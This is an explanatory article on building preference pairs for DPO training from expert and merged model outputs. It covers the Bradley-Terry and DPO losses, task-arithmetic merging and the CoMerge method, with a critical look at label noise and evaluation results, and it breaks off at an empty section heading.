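# Building preference data from expert and merged model outputs

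## Preference pairs, expert models and merged models

A language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further on smaller, more selective data so that it follows instructions, writes usable code or refuses dangerous requests. Much of this later training, called post-training, uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In an example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". In a real dataset, the prompt might be a programming problem and each response a page of code.

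*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers say which they prefer. These comparisons are often easier to collect than answers that experts write from scratch. For example, about 40 screened contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI published in 2022, according to a university lecture on annotation, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 18 Preference Annotation RLHF* (2025). A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs.

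Human preference data still costs money and time to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists operational complexity and the cost of collection among the main challenges. Privacy makes collection harder for companies that tune models on their customers' data. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes mixing human and AI labels, points out that these companies are often not allowed to see the whole corpus, so subject experts inside the customer's own organisation have to label it. Models also learn the labellers' habits, so if labellers favour long or polite answers, a model trained on their choices will too.

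Many developers therefore use other models to judge responses. An AI judge is a strong language model that reads the responses and scores or ranks them. A reward model is a network trained on earlier comparisons to output one number per response, and the response with the higher number becomes the chosen one. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert reports that most modern preference training of the kind described below uses labels from a strong model. This is much cheaper than using people, though a developer must still run the judge on every pair, and judges are less reliable on some samples. *RLTHF* argues that these samples are often the most important ones for adapting a base model to a specialised task.

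### From comparisons to a training loss

To train on pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects "this response is better" to something a computer can optimise. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

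$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. *Lecture 8* of the same course stresses that the model is a drastic simplification, since a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and whatever else influenced the labeller.

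Before 2023 the common recipe had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward responses. They added a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. In symbols, they looked for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

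where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this problem has an exact solution on paper. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

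$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the negative logarithm of the resulting preference probability, averaged over all pairs. For one pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, and with $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training, the loss is

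$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training therefore uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began.

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Hugging Face's tool. The reference model is normally the starting model itself, so both log-ratios begin at zero. The margin, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid, is then also zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ for every pair. If training moves the chosen response's log-ratio to +5 and the rejected one's to −5, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (5 - (-5)) = 1.0$, the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.731, and the loss falls to 0.313. A log-ratio of +5 makes the whole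 response about 148 times more probable than before, which is an average rise of about 1% per token over a response of 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Each pair contributes to the update in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so its contribution shrinks as the model gets the pair right. In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at the end. A pair that the model orders wrongly has a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

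With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so moving the model further would barely reduce the loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin would be 0.1 and the loss still 0.644, so training would keep moving the model. A high beta therefore keeps the model near the reference, while a low beta lets it move further away, with the risk that it over-optimises.

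The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one therefore give the same loss, 0.313, as +5 and −5, even though the chosen response has become less probable in the first case. Lambert shows a real training run in which the margin widens while the chosen response's probability drifts down, and Hugging Face says DPO typically lowers its loss by suppressing the rejected response.

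Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is an older, simpler alternative to DPO and usually the stage before it. It trains a model to imitate given responses by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which doesn't include the rejected response. In the sky example, SFT raises the probability of "blue" and slightly lowers that of every other continuation, because probabilities sum to one, but it doesn't single out "green". Changing the rejected response therefore has no effect on a model trained with SFT, but it does change what a model learns under DPO.

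### Expert models and merging

Developers often fine-tune separate copies of a general base model for different domains, and each copy is called an expert model. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built 40 experts for research from eight base models in the Llama and Gemma families (2 to 9 billion parameters). The experts cover five domains: instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. The researchers made most of them by SFT on data from the domain. The safety data, for instance, mixes harmful and harmless requests. For mathematics on the larger models, they added a round of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of sampled answers against one another.

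An expert in this sense is only an authority relative to its siblings. A 2-billion-parameter mathematics expert still gets plenty of problems wrong.

Running five experts side by side takes a lot of computing power, and the developer has to choose which one answers each request. Model merging avoids this by combining the experts' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into a single model of the original size. Unlike training one model on all five datasets, it does not require access to the training data, which may be private or belong to teams that do not work together. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, contrast merging with ensembling, which keeps every model and combines their outputs at run time.

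The simplest serious method is Task Arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It rests on the task vector, an expert's weights minus the weights of the base model:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$$

A task vector is a complete list of what fine-tuning changed. To merge $N$ experts, the developer adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by one shared coefficient $\lambda$ and adds the result to the base:

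$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau_i$$

With one expert and $\lambda = 1$, this returns the expert, and with $\lambda = 1/N$ it is a plain average of the experts' weights. Ilharco et al. chose $\lambda$ by testing values on held-out data. Without such data, the customary value is 0.4. The subtraction only makes sense if the experts share a base, and even that may not be enough. He et al. cite a merge of CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat, both descendants of Llama 2, that badly damaged performance.

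Researchers judge a merged model by its normalised performance, which is its score on a task divided by the relevant expert's score. A value of 1.0 means the merged model matches the expert. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, merging two experts kept 98.9% of the experts' accuracy on average. With all eight experts, the best merge kept 91.2%, which is impressive for a method that consists of addition but a larger loss than with two.

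The loss comes from interference, which means that the experts' weight changes conflict. Consider a safety expert and a mathematics expert and just two of the weights they share, with invented numbers:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety expert's change | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Mathematics expert's change | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sum | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Merged model's change (λ = 0.4) | +0.08 | +0.12 |

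The two changes partly cancel, and the merged model receives 16% of the safety expert's change at weight A and 30% at weight B. If both experts' changes at A matter for their tasks, the merged change there is a bad compromise because it is far too small for safety and in the wrong direction for mathematics. A larger coefficient does not help. Restoring the full +0.50 at A would take $\lambda = 2.5$, which overshoots at B (+0.75 instead of +0.40) and moves A even further from the mathematics expert's value. If the mathematics expert's −0.10 at B is a by-product of training that does nothing for mathematics, the problem there is milder, but the −0.10 still reduces a change that safety depends on.

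Yadav, Tam and colleagues identified these two causes of interference in *TIES-Merging* (2023): opposite signs, and redundant changes that obscure important ones. Redundancy was widespread. Across eleven tasks, they could undo all but the largest 20% of each expert's changes to the base model and keep comparable performance. Opposite signs appeared among the remaining, important changes even with only two experts, and became more frequent as they added more. Most merges nonetheless do better than the example suggests, probably because real task vectors have many entries and tend not to point in opposing directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of their image models were close to orthogonal, meaning nearly unrelated in direction. Interference usually makes a merged model somewhat worse than each expert in that expert's own domain, but seldom makes it useless.

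### Labelling by source

A merged output is text generated by a model whose weights were merged before it received a prompt, not two responses spliced together.

An expert model and a slightly degraded merged model built from it are a tempting source of preference pairs, because the developer needs only prompts and the computing time to generate two answers to each. *CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing merged models, gives each prompt to both models, then marks the expert's response as chosen and the merged model's as rejected. No human, judge or reward model compares the two responses. This kind of mark is a source label, meaning that it depends only on which model or person wrote the response.

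The developer marks the expert's response as better in every pair, on the assumption that a model that is better on average in its domain gives the better response each time. Suppose a mathematics expert solves 85 out of 100 problems and the merged model solves 75 of the same problems. Both must be right on at least 60 of them, and for those problems the developer ranks one correct answer above another.

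Under the Bradley-Terry model, human labellers comparing two equally good answers would split about evenly, so their labels would roughly cancel out over many such pairs. Labels based on source always favour the expert, even when the two answers are nearly equal or when the expert is wrong and the merged model is right. DPO cannot distinguish these pairs from sound ones because its loss takes the labels as given. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that experts can err, that merged outputs can be perfectly acceptable, and that such pairs introduce label noise, a mismatch between the labels and the true order of quality.

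## Training a merged model to prefer its experts' outputs

Despite the label noise, Zheng and colleagues report that CoMerge brings a merged model to 99.7% of its experts' performance on average, more than any other merging method they tried. Much of the improvement comes from adjusting the merge, which doesn't require rejected responses. Using rejected responses improves performance further, but in the main experiment the entire net gain from them is in instruction following.

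### Writing the pairs

Zheng and colleagues merged five experts, one for each MergeBench domain. Their largest base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from each expert's training set, 5,000 in all. For each prompt, the expert for that domain wrote the chosen response, and a Task Arithmetic merge of all five experts wrote the rejected one. The merge used the usual shared coefficient of 0.4. The experts and the merged model sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and could write up to 1,024 new tokens per response.

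The safety prompts came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of harmful and harmless requests. One example from He and colleagues is a request for the medical conditions of people who had a flu vaccine last year. A good safety expert refuses. The merged model may also refuse, refuse less clearly, or invent medical records, but the expert's response is labeled as preferred in each case.

Zheng and colleagues describe the merged model's responses as "hard negatives", meaning rejected responses close enough to good ones to be instructive. They expect these responses to contain hallucinations and faulty logic, and to use the wrong style for the domain. However, the procedure has no step for finding prompts on which the experts' weight changes conflict.

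Two features of the design probably reduce label noise. The prompts come from the expert's own training data, so the expert should do better on them than on new prompts. The rejected responses come from a model merged with the default value of 0.4, which nobody tuned for these experts, so that model may be worse than the best available merge.

### Adjusting the merge

DPO usually adjusts every weight in a model. In CoMerge, the base model and the task vectors stay frozen, and DPO adjusts only the coefficients that multiply the task vectors. Task Arithmetic has one coefficient $\lambda$ for everything, whereas CoMerge has a separate one for each expert in each weight tensor. A weight tensor is a block of weights with a single job, such as the matrix that produces the "queries" in one layer's attention mechanism. Tensor $p$ of the merged model is

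$$\theta_p = \theta_{\mathrm{base},p} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_{p,i}\,\hat{\tau}_{i,p}$$

where $\hat{\tau}_{i,p}$ is expert $i$'s change to that tensor, after some compression. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with nine adjustable tensors each (four for attention, three for the feed-forward part and two for normalisation) and one more at the end, which makes 289. With five experts, that gives 1,445 coefficients. The input embeddings and the output layer keep the base model's values.

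Having so few coefficients limits what training can do. It can scale an expert's change to a tensor, but it can't introduce a change that no expert made. In the earlier example with two weights, no shared coefficient could recover the safety expert's changes (+0.50 at A and +0.40 at B) because of the mathematics expert's changes (−0.30 and −0.10). If both weights belong to one tensor, separate coefficients of 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for mathematics give +0.44 and +0.38, close to the safety expert's changes. Most of the mathematics expert's change to this tensor is lost, but that does little harm if mathematics depends mostly on other tensors, where the coefficients can favour it. If both experts depend on their own value of weight A, no choice of coefficients can preserve both values.

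The effect of a preference pair on a coefficient follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \lambda_{p,i}} = \left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \theta_p},\; \hat{\tau}_{i,p} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". Training raises a coefficient if moving that tensor further along the expert's change would make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Every pair affects the coefficients of all five experts, so a mathematics pair can reduce the safety expert's share of a tensor.

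All coefficients start at 0.4, and this initial merged model also serves as DPO's reference model. It is built in nearly the same way as the model that wrote the rejected responses, apart from the compression. Training therefore pushes the merged model away from text it would likely have written at the start.

Zheng and colleagues compress each task vector in two steps. They first keep the largest 10% of its entries and set the rest to zero, a harsher version of the trimming in TIES-Merging. They then replace large matrices with low-rank approximations (products of thinner matrices, with rank at most 1,500) wherever this saves storage. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the saving is about 27%. They chose both settings in advance and did not test others.

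Training runs for 280 steps of 16 pairs, slightly less than one pass through the 5,000, with $\beta = 0.1$. The learning rate of 0.01 would be far too high for ordinary weights, but a step of that size changes a coefficient of 0.4 by only 2.5%. After training, the developer puts the learned coefficients into the formula for $\theta_p$ to get a single model of the original size.

### Results with Llama-3.1-8B

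Zheng and colleagues tested the resulting model on MergeBench's 12 datasets. They averaged normalised performance over the datasets in each domain, then averaged the five domain scores, so IFEval, the only instruction-following dataset, contributes 20% of the final score, while each of the four safety datasets contributes 5%.

They also adapted the protocol. For instance, they gave the models four worked examples before each problem in the MATH dataset instead of none, and they cut the multilingual questions from about 108,000 to 12,000 in four European languages. Such changes can alter how the methods rank. In He and colleagues' original results for this base model, Task Arithmetic scores 90.0% and Dataless Localize-and-Stitch, which merges only the largest entries of each task vector, scores 95.2%. Under the adapted protocol, Task Arithmetic scores 95.4% and Dataless Localize-and-Stitch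 scores 90.2%. Scores are comparable only within the same protocol, and a lead of a point or two may disappear under a different one.

The table gives the adapted scores for the main comparisons. The column for the other four domains is an unweighted mean calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Adjusts | Instruction following | Other four domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic, tuned | one shared coefficient | 0.8687 | 0.975 | 0.9538 |
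| AdaMerging, adapted | 1,445 coefficients | 0.9356 | 0.990 | 0.9788 |
| CoMerge | 1,445 coefficients | 0.9952 | 0.997 | 0.9968 |
| Full-parameter DPO | all weights | 0.9331 | 1.015 | 0.9983 |

The Task Arithmetic score uses the coefficient that performed best when He et al. tested ten values on substitute validation tasks. This tuned merge is a fairer baseline than the untuned merge that generated the rejected responses.

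AdaMerging is the most informative comparison here because it used the same 5,000 prompts, compression and 1,445 coefficients, which also started from 0.4. The original method, designed for classifiers, learns coefficients that make the merged model's predictions more confident. Zheng and colleagues adapted it by having the merged model write a response to each prompt, then adjusting the coefficients to reduce its uncertainty at every token. This requires no expert responses or preference pairs. In MergeBench, He and colleagues had left out AdaMerging, partly because they feared that training for confidence would increase hallucinations.

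Without using any expert outputs, it nonetheless closes 0.0250 of the 0.0430 gap between tuned Task Arithmetic and CoMerge, which is more than half. Some of that gain may come from the compression, which the Task Arithmetic baseline did not use.

Full-parameter DPO trains on the same pairs from nearly the same starting point and scores 0.0015 higher than CoMerge. The two are effectively tied, but CoMerge is much better at instruction following, while full-parameter DPO is better on average in the other domains.

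### What the rejected responses add

To test whether the rejected responses matter, Zheng and colleagues trained the same 1,445 coefficients by SFT on the chosen responses alone. This version scored 0.9842, compared with 0.9968 for CoMerge, and they conclude that imitating the chosen responses is not enough.

The domain scores support a narrower conclusion, because instruction following accounts for the entire gain in the average. Adding the rejected responses raised instruction following from 0.9283 to 0.9952. It is one of five equally weighted domains, so this gain of 0.0669 adds $0.0669 / 5 = 0.0134$ to the average, which rose by only 0.0126. The other four domains therefore had a small combined loss. Safety rose slightly, so the net loss was in mathematics, coding and multilingual understanding, at about 0.004 per domain.

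A second pair of runs has the same pattern. Here each expert had one coefficient for the whole model, so training adjusted five numbers instead of 1,445:

| Coefficients | Training | Instruction following | Other four domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per expert | Imitation only | 0.9117 | 0.982 | 0.9679 |
| One per expert | DPO with rejected responses | 0.9857 | 0.981 | 0.9822 |
| One per expert and tensor | Imitation only | 0.9283 | 0.998 | 0.9842 |
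| One per expert and tensor | DPO with rejected responses (CoMerge) | 0.9952 | 0.997 | 0.9968 |

With five coefficients, the rejected responses again improved instruction following (by 0.0740) and left the mean of the other domains almost unchanged. Finer coefficients mainly improved the other domains. Under DPO, going from five coefficients to 1,445 raised the average by 0.0146, and instruction following contributed only 0.0019 of that. The gains from the rejected responses and the finer coefficients are almost exactly additive, as one would expect if the two mostly fix different problems.

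The learned coefficients suggest why the finer division helps. The instruction-following expert's coefficients are larger in the early and middle layers, while those for safety, coding and multilingual understanding increase in later layers. A single coefficient per expert could not vary by layer in this way. The pattern is only descriptive, though, because Zheng and colleagues did not test what happens when they change particular layers.

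The instruction-following gain was measured on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) explains that IFEval covers instructions a program can verify, such as a required output format, keyword or length. Zheng and colleagues count a prompt as a success only if the response follows every instruction in it, with some leniency about formatting. A gain of 0.0669 relative to the expert's score corresponds to at most 36 prompts. If the expert succeeds on 80% of prompts (an assumption for illustration), the gain is about 29 prompts, or 5.4 percentage points, roughly twice the standard error from having only 541 prompts. Luck with the prompts is therefore an unlikely explanation, but each version was trained only once.

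A larger doubt is whether the improvement extends beyond IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for post-training, introduced a separate test with 52 other constraints to distinguish a general ability to follow constraints from overfitting to those 25. MergeBench's instruction-following expert learned from Tulu 3 data for precise instruction following, and CoMerge takes its instruction-following prompts from that expert's training set. A test on unfamiliar constraints would therefore be especially useful, but Zheng and colleagues used only IFEval.

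IFEval results can also diverge from other measures of quality. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selecting better training examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality but not for IFEval, where training on the full dataset worked best.

A more favourable reading is that a method for repairing merges should have its largest effect on instruction following, where tuned Task Arithmetic had lost the most. Imitation had already brought the other domains to an average of 0.998 of the experts' level, leaving less to repair. It is possible to exceed that level, since full-parameter DPO reached 1.015, but the experiment would probably have missed a small benefit in those domains.

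The imitation-only version may also be a weak opponent. It learns from one sampled response per prompt, whereas other methods extract much more from an expert. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging*, train one coefficient per expert and layer to match the expert's internal activations and its full probability distribution over the next token. For expert $k$, the second part of their loss is

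$$T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k^{(T)} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{merged}}^{(T)}\big)$$

where $p^{(T)}$ is a model's next-token distribution after softening by a temperature $T$. A sampled response records which word the expert happened to pick, but this loss uses the probability of every word it could have picked. The method needs only 5 to 10 unlabelled prompts per domain and no rejected responses. A further penalty discourages the coefficients from moving far from their starting values, which come from a tuned Task Arithmetic merge.

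Zhang and colleagues merged chat, mathematics and code experts built on Mistral-7B, and report better overall results than with the other merging methods they tested, including AdaMerging. Zheng and colleagues did not compare CoMerge with Zhang and colleagues' method. The CoMerge ablation shows that training with rejected responses improves on plain SFT in this setting, but not whether it would improve on a stronger form of imitation.

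### Smaller models and repeated runs

Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller base models, with three training seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.

| Base model | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation | Best other merging method | Full-parameter DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.9706 | 0.9665 | 0.9727 | 0.9699 ± 0.0032 | 0.9649 (Dataless Localize-and-Stitch) | 0.9619 |
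| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.9338 | 0.9314 | 0.9312 | 0.9321 ± 0.0014 | 0.9324 (RegMean++) | 0.9295 |

On the Llama model, all three CoMerge runs beat the best alternative by at least 0.0016. On Gemma, CoMerge nearly ties with RegMean++, a method that chooses the merged weights so that each layer's outputs resemble the experts'. CoMerge's mean is 0.0003 lower, and only one of its three runs is ahead. But the best alternative is different for each base model, and CoMerge is at or near the top on all of them.

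These standard deviations understate the uncertainty because all three seeds reuse one pool of preference pairs, which excludes the effect of drawing other prompts or sampling other responses. The competing methods have one run each. The 8B model has no multi-seed result, so the headline score of 0.9968 and every ablation come from single runs. If runs on the 8B model vary about as much as those on the 3B model, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The 0.0126 gain over imitation would then be nearly three times that, and the 0.0015 deficit to full-parameter DPO would be well within that variation.

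The instruction-following gain is also less consistent than the averages suggest. On the 3B Llama model, CoMerge scored 0.9707 in that domain, against 0.8488 for tuned Task Arithmetic. On Gemma it scored 0.9385, below Task Arithmetic's 0.9599, and its overall advantage came mainly from mathematics. Zheng and colleagues ran the imitation-only ablation on the 8B model alone, so it's unclear what the rejected responses contributed to either result.

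On both smaller models, adjusting about 1,300 to 1,400 coefficients worked better than adjusting all the weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the restriction acts as regularisation, which keeps training from fitting chance patterns in the data. This seems especially plausible for source labels, because a few coefficients per tensor can capture only tendencies that many pairs share, whereas training billions of weights can also fit the peculiarities of individual pairs, including wrongly labelled ones.

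### Cost

For the 8B model, CoMerge reached its best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) after 38.3 minutes on one NVIDIA H20 GPU with 96 GB of memory. Full-parameter DPO took about 24 minutes on four of these GPUs, or 95.9 GPU-minutes. CoMerge therefore used 60% less GPU time, although it took longer to run.

The main practical advantage of CoMerge is that it can run on one GPU. Full-parameter training with a standard optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for each of eight billion weights, while CoMerge's optimiser tracks 1,445 numbers. Both methods must run the whole model forwards and backwards for every pair, so the saving in computation is much smaller than the reduction in trained parameters.

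These figures include loading and compression but exclude generating the pairs, a step both methods share. With 5,000 prompts and two responses to each, that step can produce up to 10 million tokens. The figures also exclude evaluation and any training after the best checkpoint. A developer doesn't know in advance which checkpoint will be best, so they have to finish the run and evaluate several. If Zheng and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its benchmark score, as their description suggests, then 0.9968 and 0.9983 are both somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of several results on the same benchmark.

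### Using preference pairs during the merge

CoMerge creates its own pairs and uses them to adjust an existing merge. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, instead use existing pairs while combining the experts. Their pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assign each pair to the value with the largest rating gap in favour of the chosen response, discard pairs with no such gap, and train one expert per value with DPO. To merge the experts, they keep the largest 20% of each expert's weight changes and take a vote on the sign at each weight, as in TIES-Merging. They use 128 pairs per value to estimate which direction each weight should move in to favour the chosen responses, then give surviving changes in that direction up to twice the normal influence. The same estimates break exact ties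 in the sign vote. On Qwen2.5-7B, this weighting raised the average over five benchmarks from 47.29 to 49.02. The merge by itself scored 35.70, below the original model's 41.18, and ordinary DPO after merging raised it to 46.39. Most of the recovery therefore came from preference training after the merge, which is also the stage at which CoMerge uses its pairs. Unlike CoMerge, which has no ratings, Kim and Lee could remove pairs whose ratings did not support the label.

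## Preferring a stronger model's outputs to a weaker model's

CoMerge takes its rejected responses from a merged model, but source labels require neither experts nor merging. They work with any two models, as long as the developer has good reason to think that one usually writes better responses. The developer then ranks models instead of individual responses. Three ranked models yield three preference pairs per prompt, and seven yield 21, without anyone reading the responses.

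Researchers have built pairs this way since 2023, using source models ranging from GPT-4 to models with half a billion parameters. Their experiments suggest that training on such pairs can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model could write itself, provided the chosen response is better than the rejected one by a clear enough margin.

### Three OpenAI models

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) ranked GPT-4 above ChatGPT and ChatGPT above InstructGPT. The ranking was based on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that uses GPT-4 to judge two models' answers to 805 instructions. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons against InstructGPT and 83.5% against ChatGPT, while ChatGPT won 89.4% against InstructGPT. The labels still depended on an AI judge, but the developer didn't have to run the judge on every training pair.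 The paper put the cost of having GPT-4 annotate five million examples, the amount of data behind Microsoft's Orca model, at $150,000.

In their smaller experiments, they trained LLaMA-7B on the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval against a copy of LLaMA-7B trained with SFT on ChatGPT's responses. Pairs that preferred GPT-4's response to InstructGPT's gave a win rate of 59.6%, GPT-4 over ChatGPT gave 56.0%, and ChatGPT over InstructGPT gave 48.6%. Replacing ChatGPT with the weaker InstructGPT for the rejected responses gained 3.6 percentage points, while replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 for the chosen responses gained 11.0.

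A model trained by plain SFT on GPT-4's responses won 61.2%, and none of these models did better. DPO was more useful as a later stage. In the next table, training starts from the copy of LLaMA-7B that had already learned from ChatGPT. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

| Further training | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4's responses, one epoch | 65.1% |
| DPO on GPT-4 over InstructGPT, one epoch | 70.4% |
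| SFT on GPT-4's responses, three epochs | 72.8% |
| SFT on GPT-4's responses, three epochs, then DPO for one | 77.3% |

DPO added 4.5 points after three epochs of SFT. The DPO model trained for longer than the SFT model it beat, although Xu and colleagues say SFT had converged by then. A larger experiment with the 13-billion-parameter Orca compares the two kinds of training more fairly. Continued SFT on GPT-4's responses left Orca's win rate against ChatGPT almost unchanged, at 50.4% compared with 50.8% before. DPO on the same prompts, with GPT-4's responses preferred to InstructGPT's, raised it to 55.0%. The DPO model also beat the SFT model in 55.8% of direct comparisons, a statistically significant difference. On another set of 218 prompts, however, both models won 51.0% of their comparisons with ChatGPT, so the advantage may depend on the kind of request.

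The training method mattered a great deal with these noisy pairs. SLiC, an alternative to DPO that uses the same margin for every pair, had a win rate of only 22.9% when trained on pairs with GPT-4's response ranked above InstructGPT's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed margin works poorly because the difference between two models' responses varies from prompt to prompt.

Reinforcement learning failed. They trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs, then trained LLaMA-7B to maximise its reward, and the resulting model won 0% of comparisons. Asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, it produced gibberish that received a reward of 34.6, while a coherent recipe from an SFT model received 22.2. They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. DPO on the same pairs did not collapse in this way.

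Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the pairs matters. They treated pairs from models far apart in the ranking as easy and pairs from closer models as hard. One run began with GPT-4 over InstructGPT and gradually replaced these pairs with ChatGPT over InstructGPT. Its win rate was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% when all the pairs were GPT-4 over InstructGPT and 68.8% when the order was reversed. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain from ordering is small relative to the noise.

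A variant kept GPT-4 as the chosen model and switched the rejected model from InstructGPT to ChatGPT during training, so that the pairs went from easy to hard. This order had a 67.3% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 70.1% for the reverse order, but it did better than the reverse on the other test set, which has 218 prompts. Overall, the evidence for sorting pairs by difficulty is weak.

Intel built its Orca pairs, a public dataset released in 2023, the same way. The chosen responses came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and the rejected ones came from Llama-2-13B-chat.

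### Ranking models by benchmark scores

A developer with a larger pool of models needs a more systematic ranking. Jung, Park and Jung (2025), in *ZEBRA*, obtain one from benchmark scores. They worked with UltraFeedback, which already contains several models' responses to each prompt, and ignored its ratings of individual responses. For each of 16 models, they collected scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and normalised them to a scale from 0 to 1. Model $i$ then has a list of $m = 6$ scores, and its overall rank depends on their mean:

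$$\text{superiority}(M_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} s_i^{(b)}$$

The label follows directly. In any pair, the response from the model with the higher mean is the chosen one.

Jung and colleagues also use the scores to decide which models to pair. Their "superiority" strategy pairs the two highest-ranked models. Their "similarity" strategy pairs models whose scores have a similar pattern across the six benchmarks, on the theory that a model learns finer distinctions from close comparisons. A hybrid strategy considers both. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two models' lists of scores, so it reflects relative strengths and weaknesses rather than overall level. For example, Llama-2-13B-chat and Llama-2-7B-chat have a similarity of 0.996 and mean scores of about 0.45 and 0.41. The 13B model's response becomes the chosen response because its mean is 0.04 higher.

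Some details of the ranking are rough. Even GPT-4 and StarChat, a far weaker coding assistant, have a similarity of 0.546, so their hybrid would easily pass the minimum of 0.1. Bard, an early Google chatbot, was no longer available for testing, so Jung and colleagues substituted the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The labels on Bard's responses therefore depend on a different model's performance.

They trained Llama and Qwen models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs and compared them with models trained on UltraFeedback's own ratings. The average benchmark score was 0.31 with either the ratings or the superiority strategy, and 0.29 with each of the other two strategies. None of the differences was statistically significant. They estimate that labelling 64,000 examples for UltraFeedback cost about $16,000, while labels based on existing benchmark scores cost nothing extra.

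Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of label are equally good, because all the trained models scored so low. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the models trained on UltraFeedback's ratings averaged 0.36, while random guessing gives 0.25. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) reports scores of 0.63 and 0.72 for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters before any such training. The evaluations differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem with ZEBRA's training or testing, which could hide a real difference between the labels.

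### Learning from two weaker models

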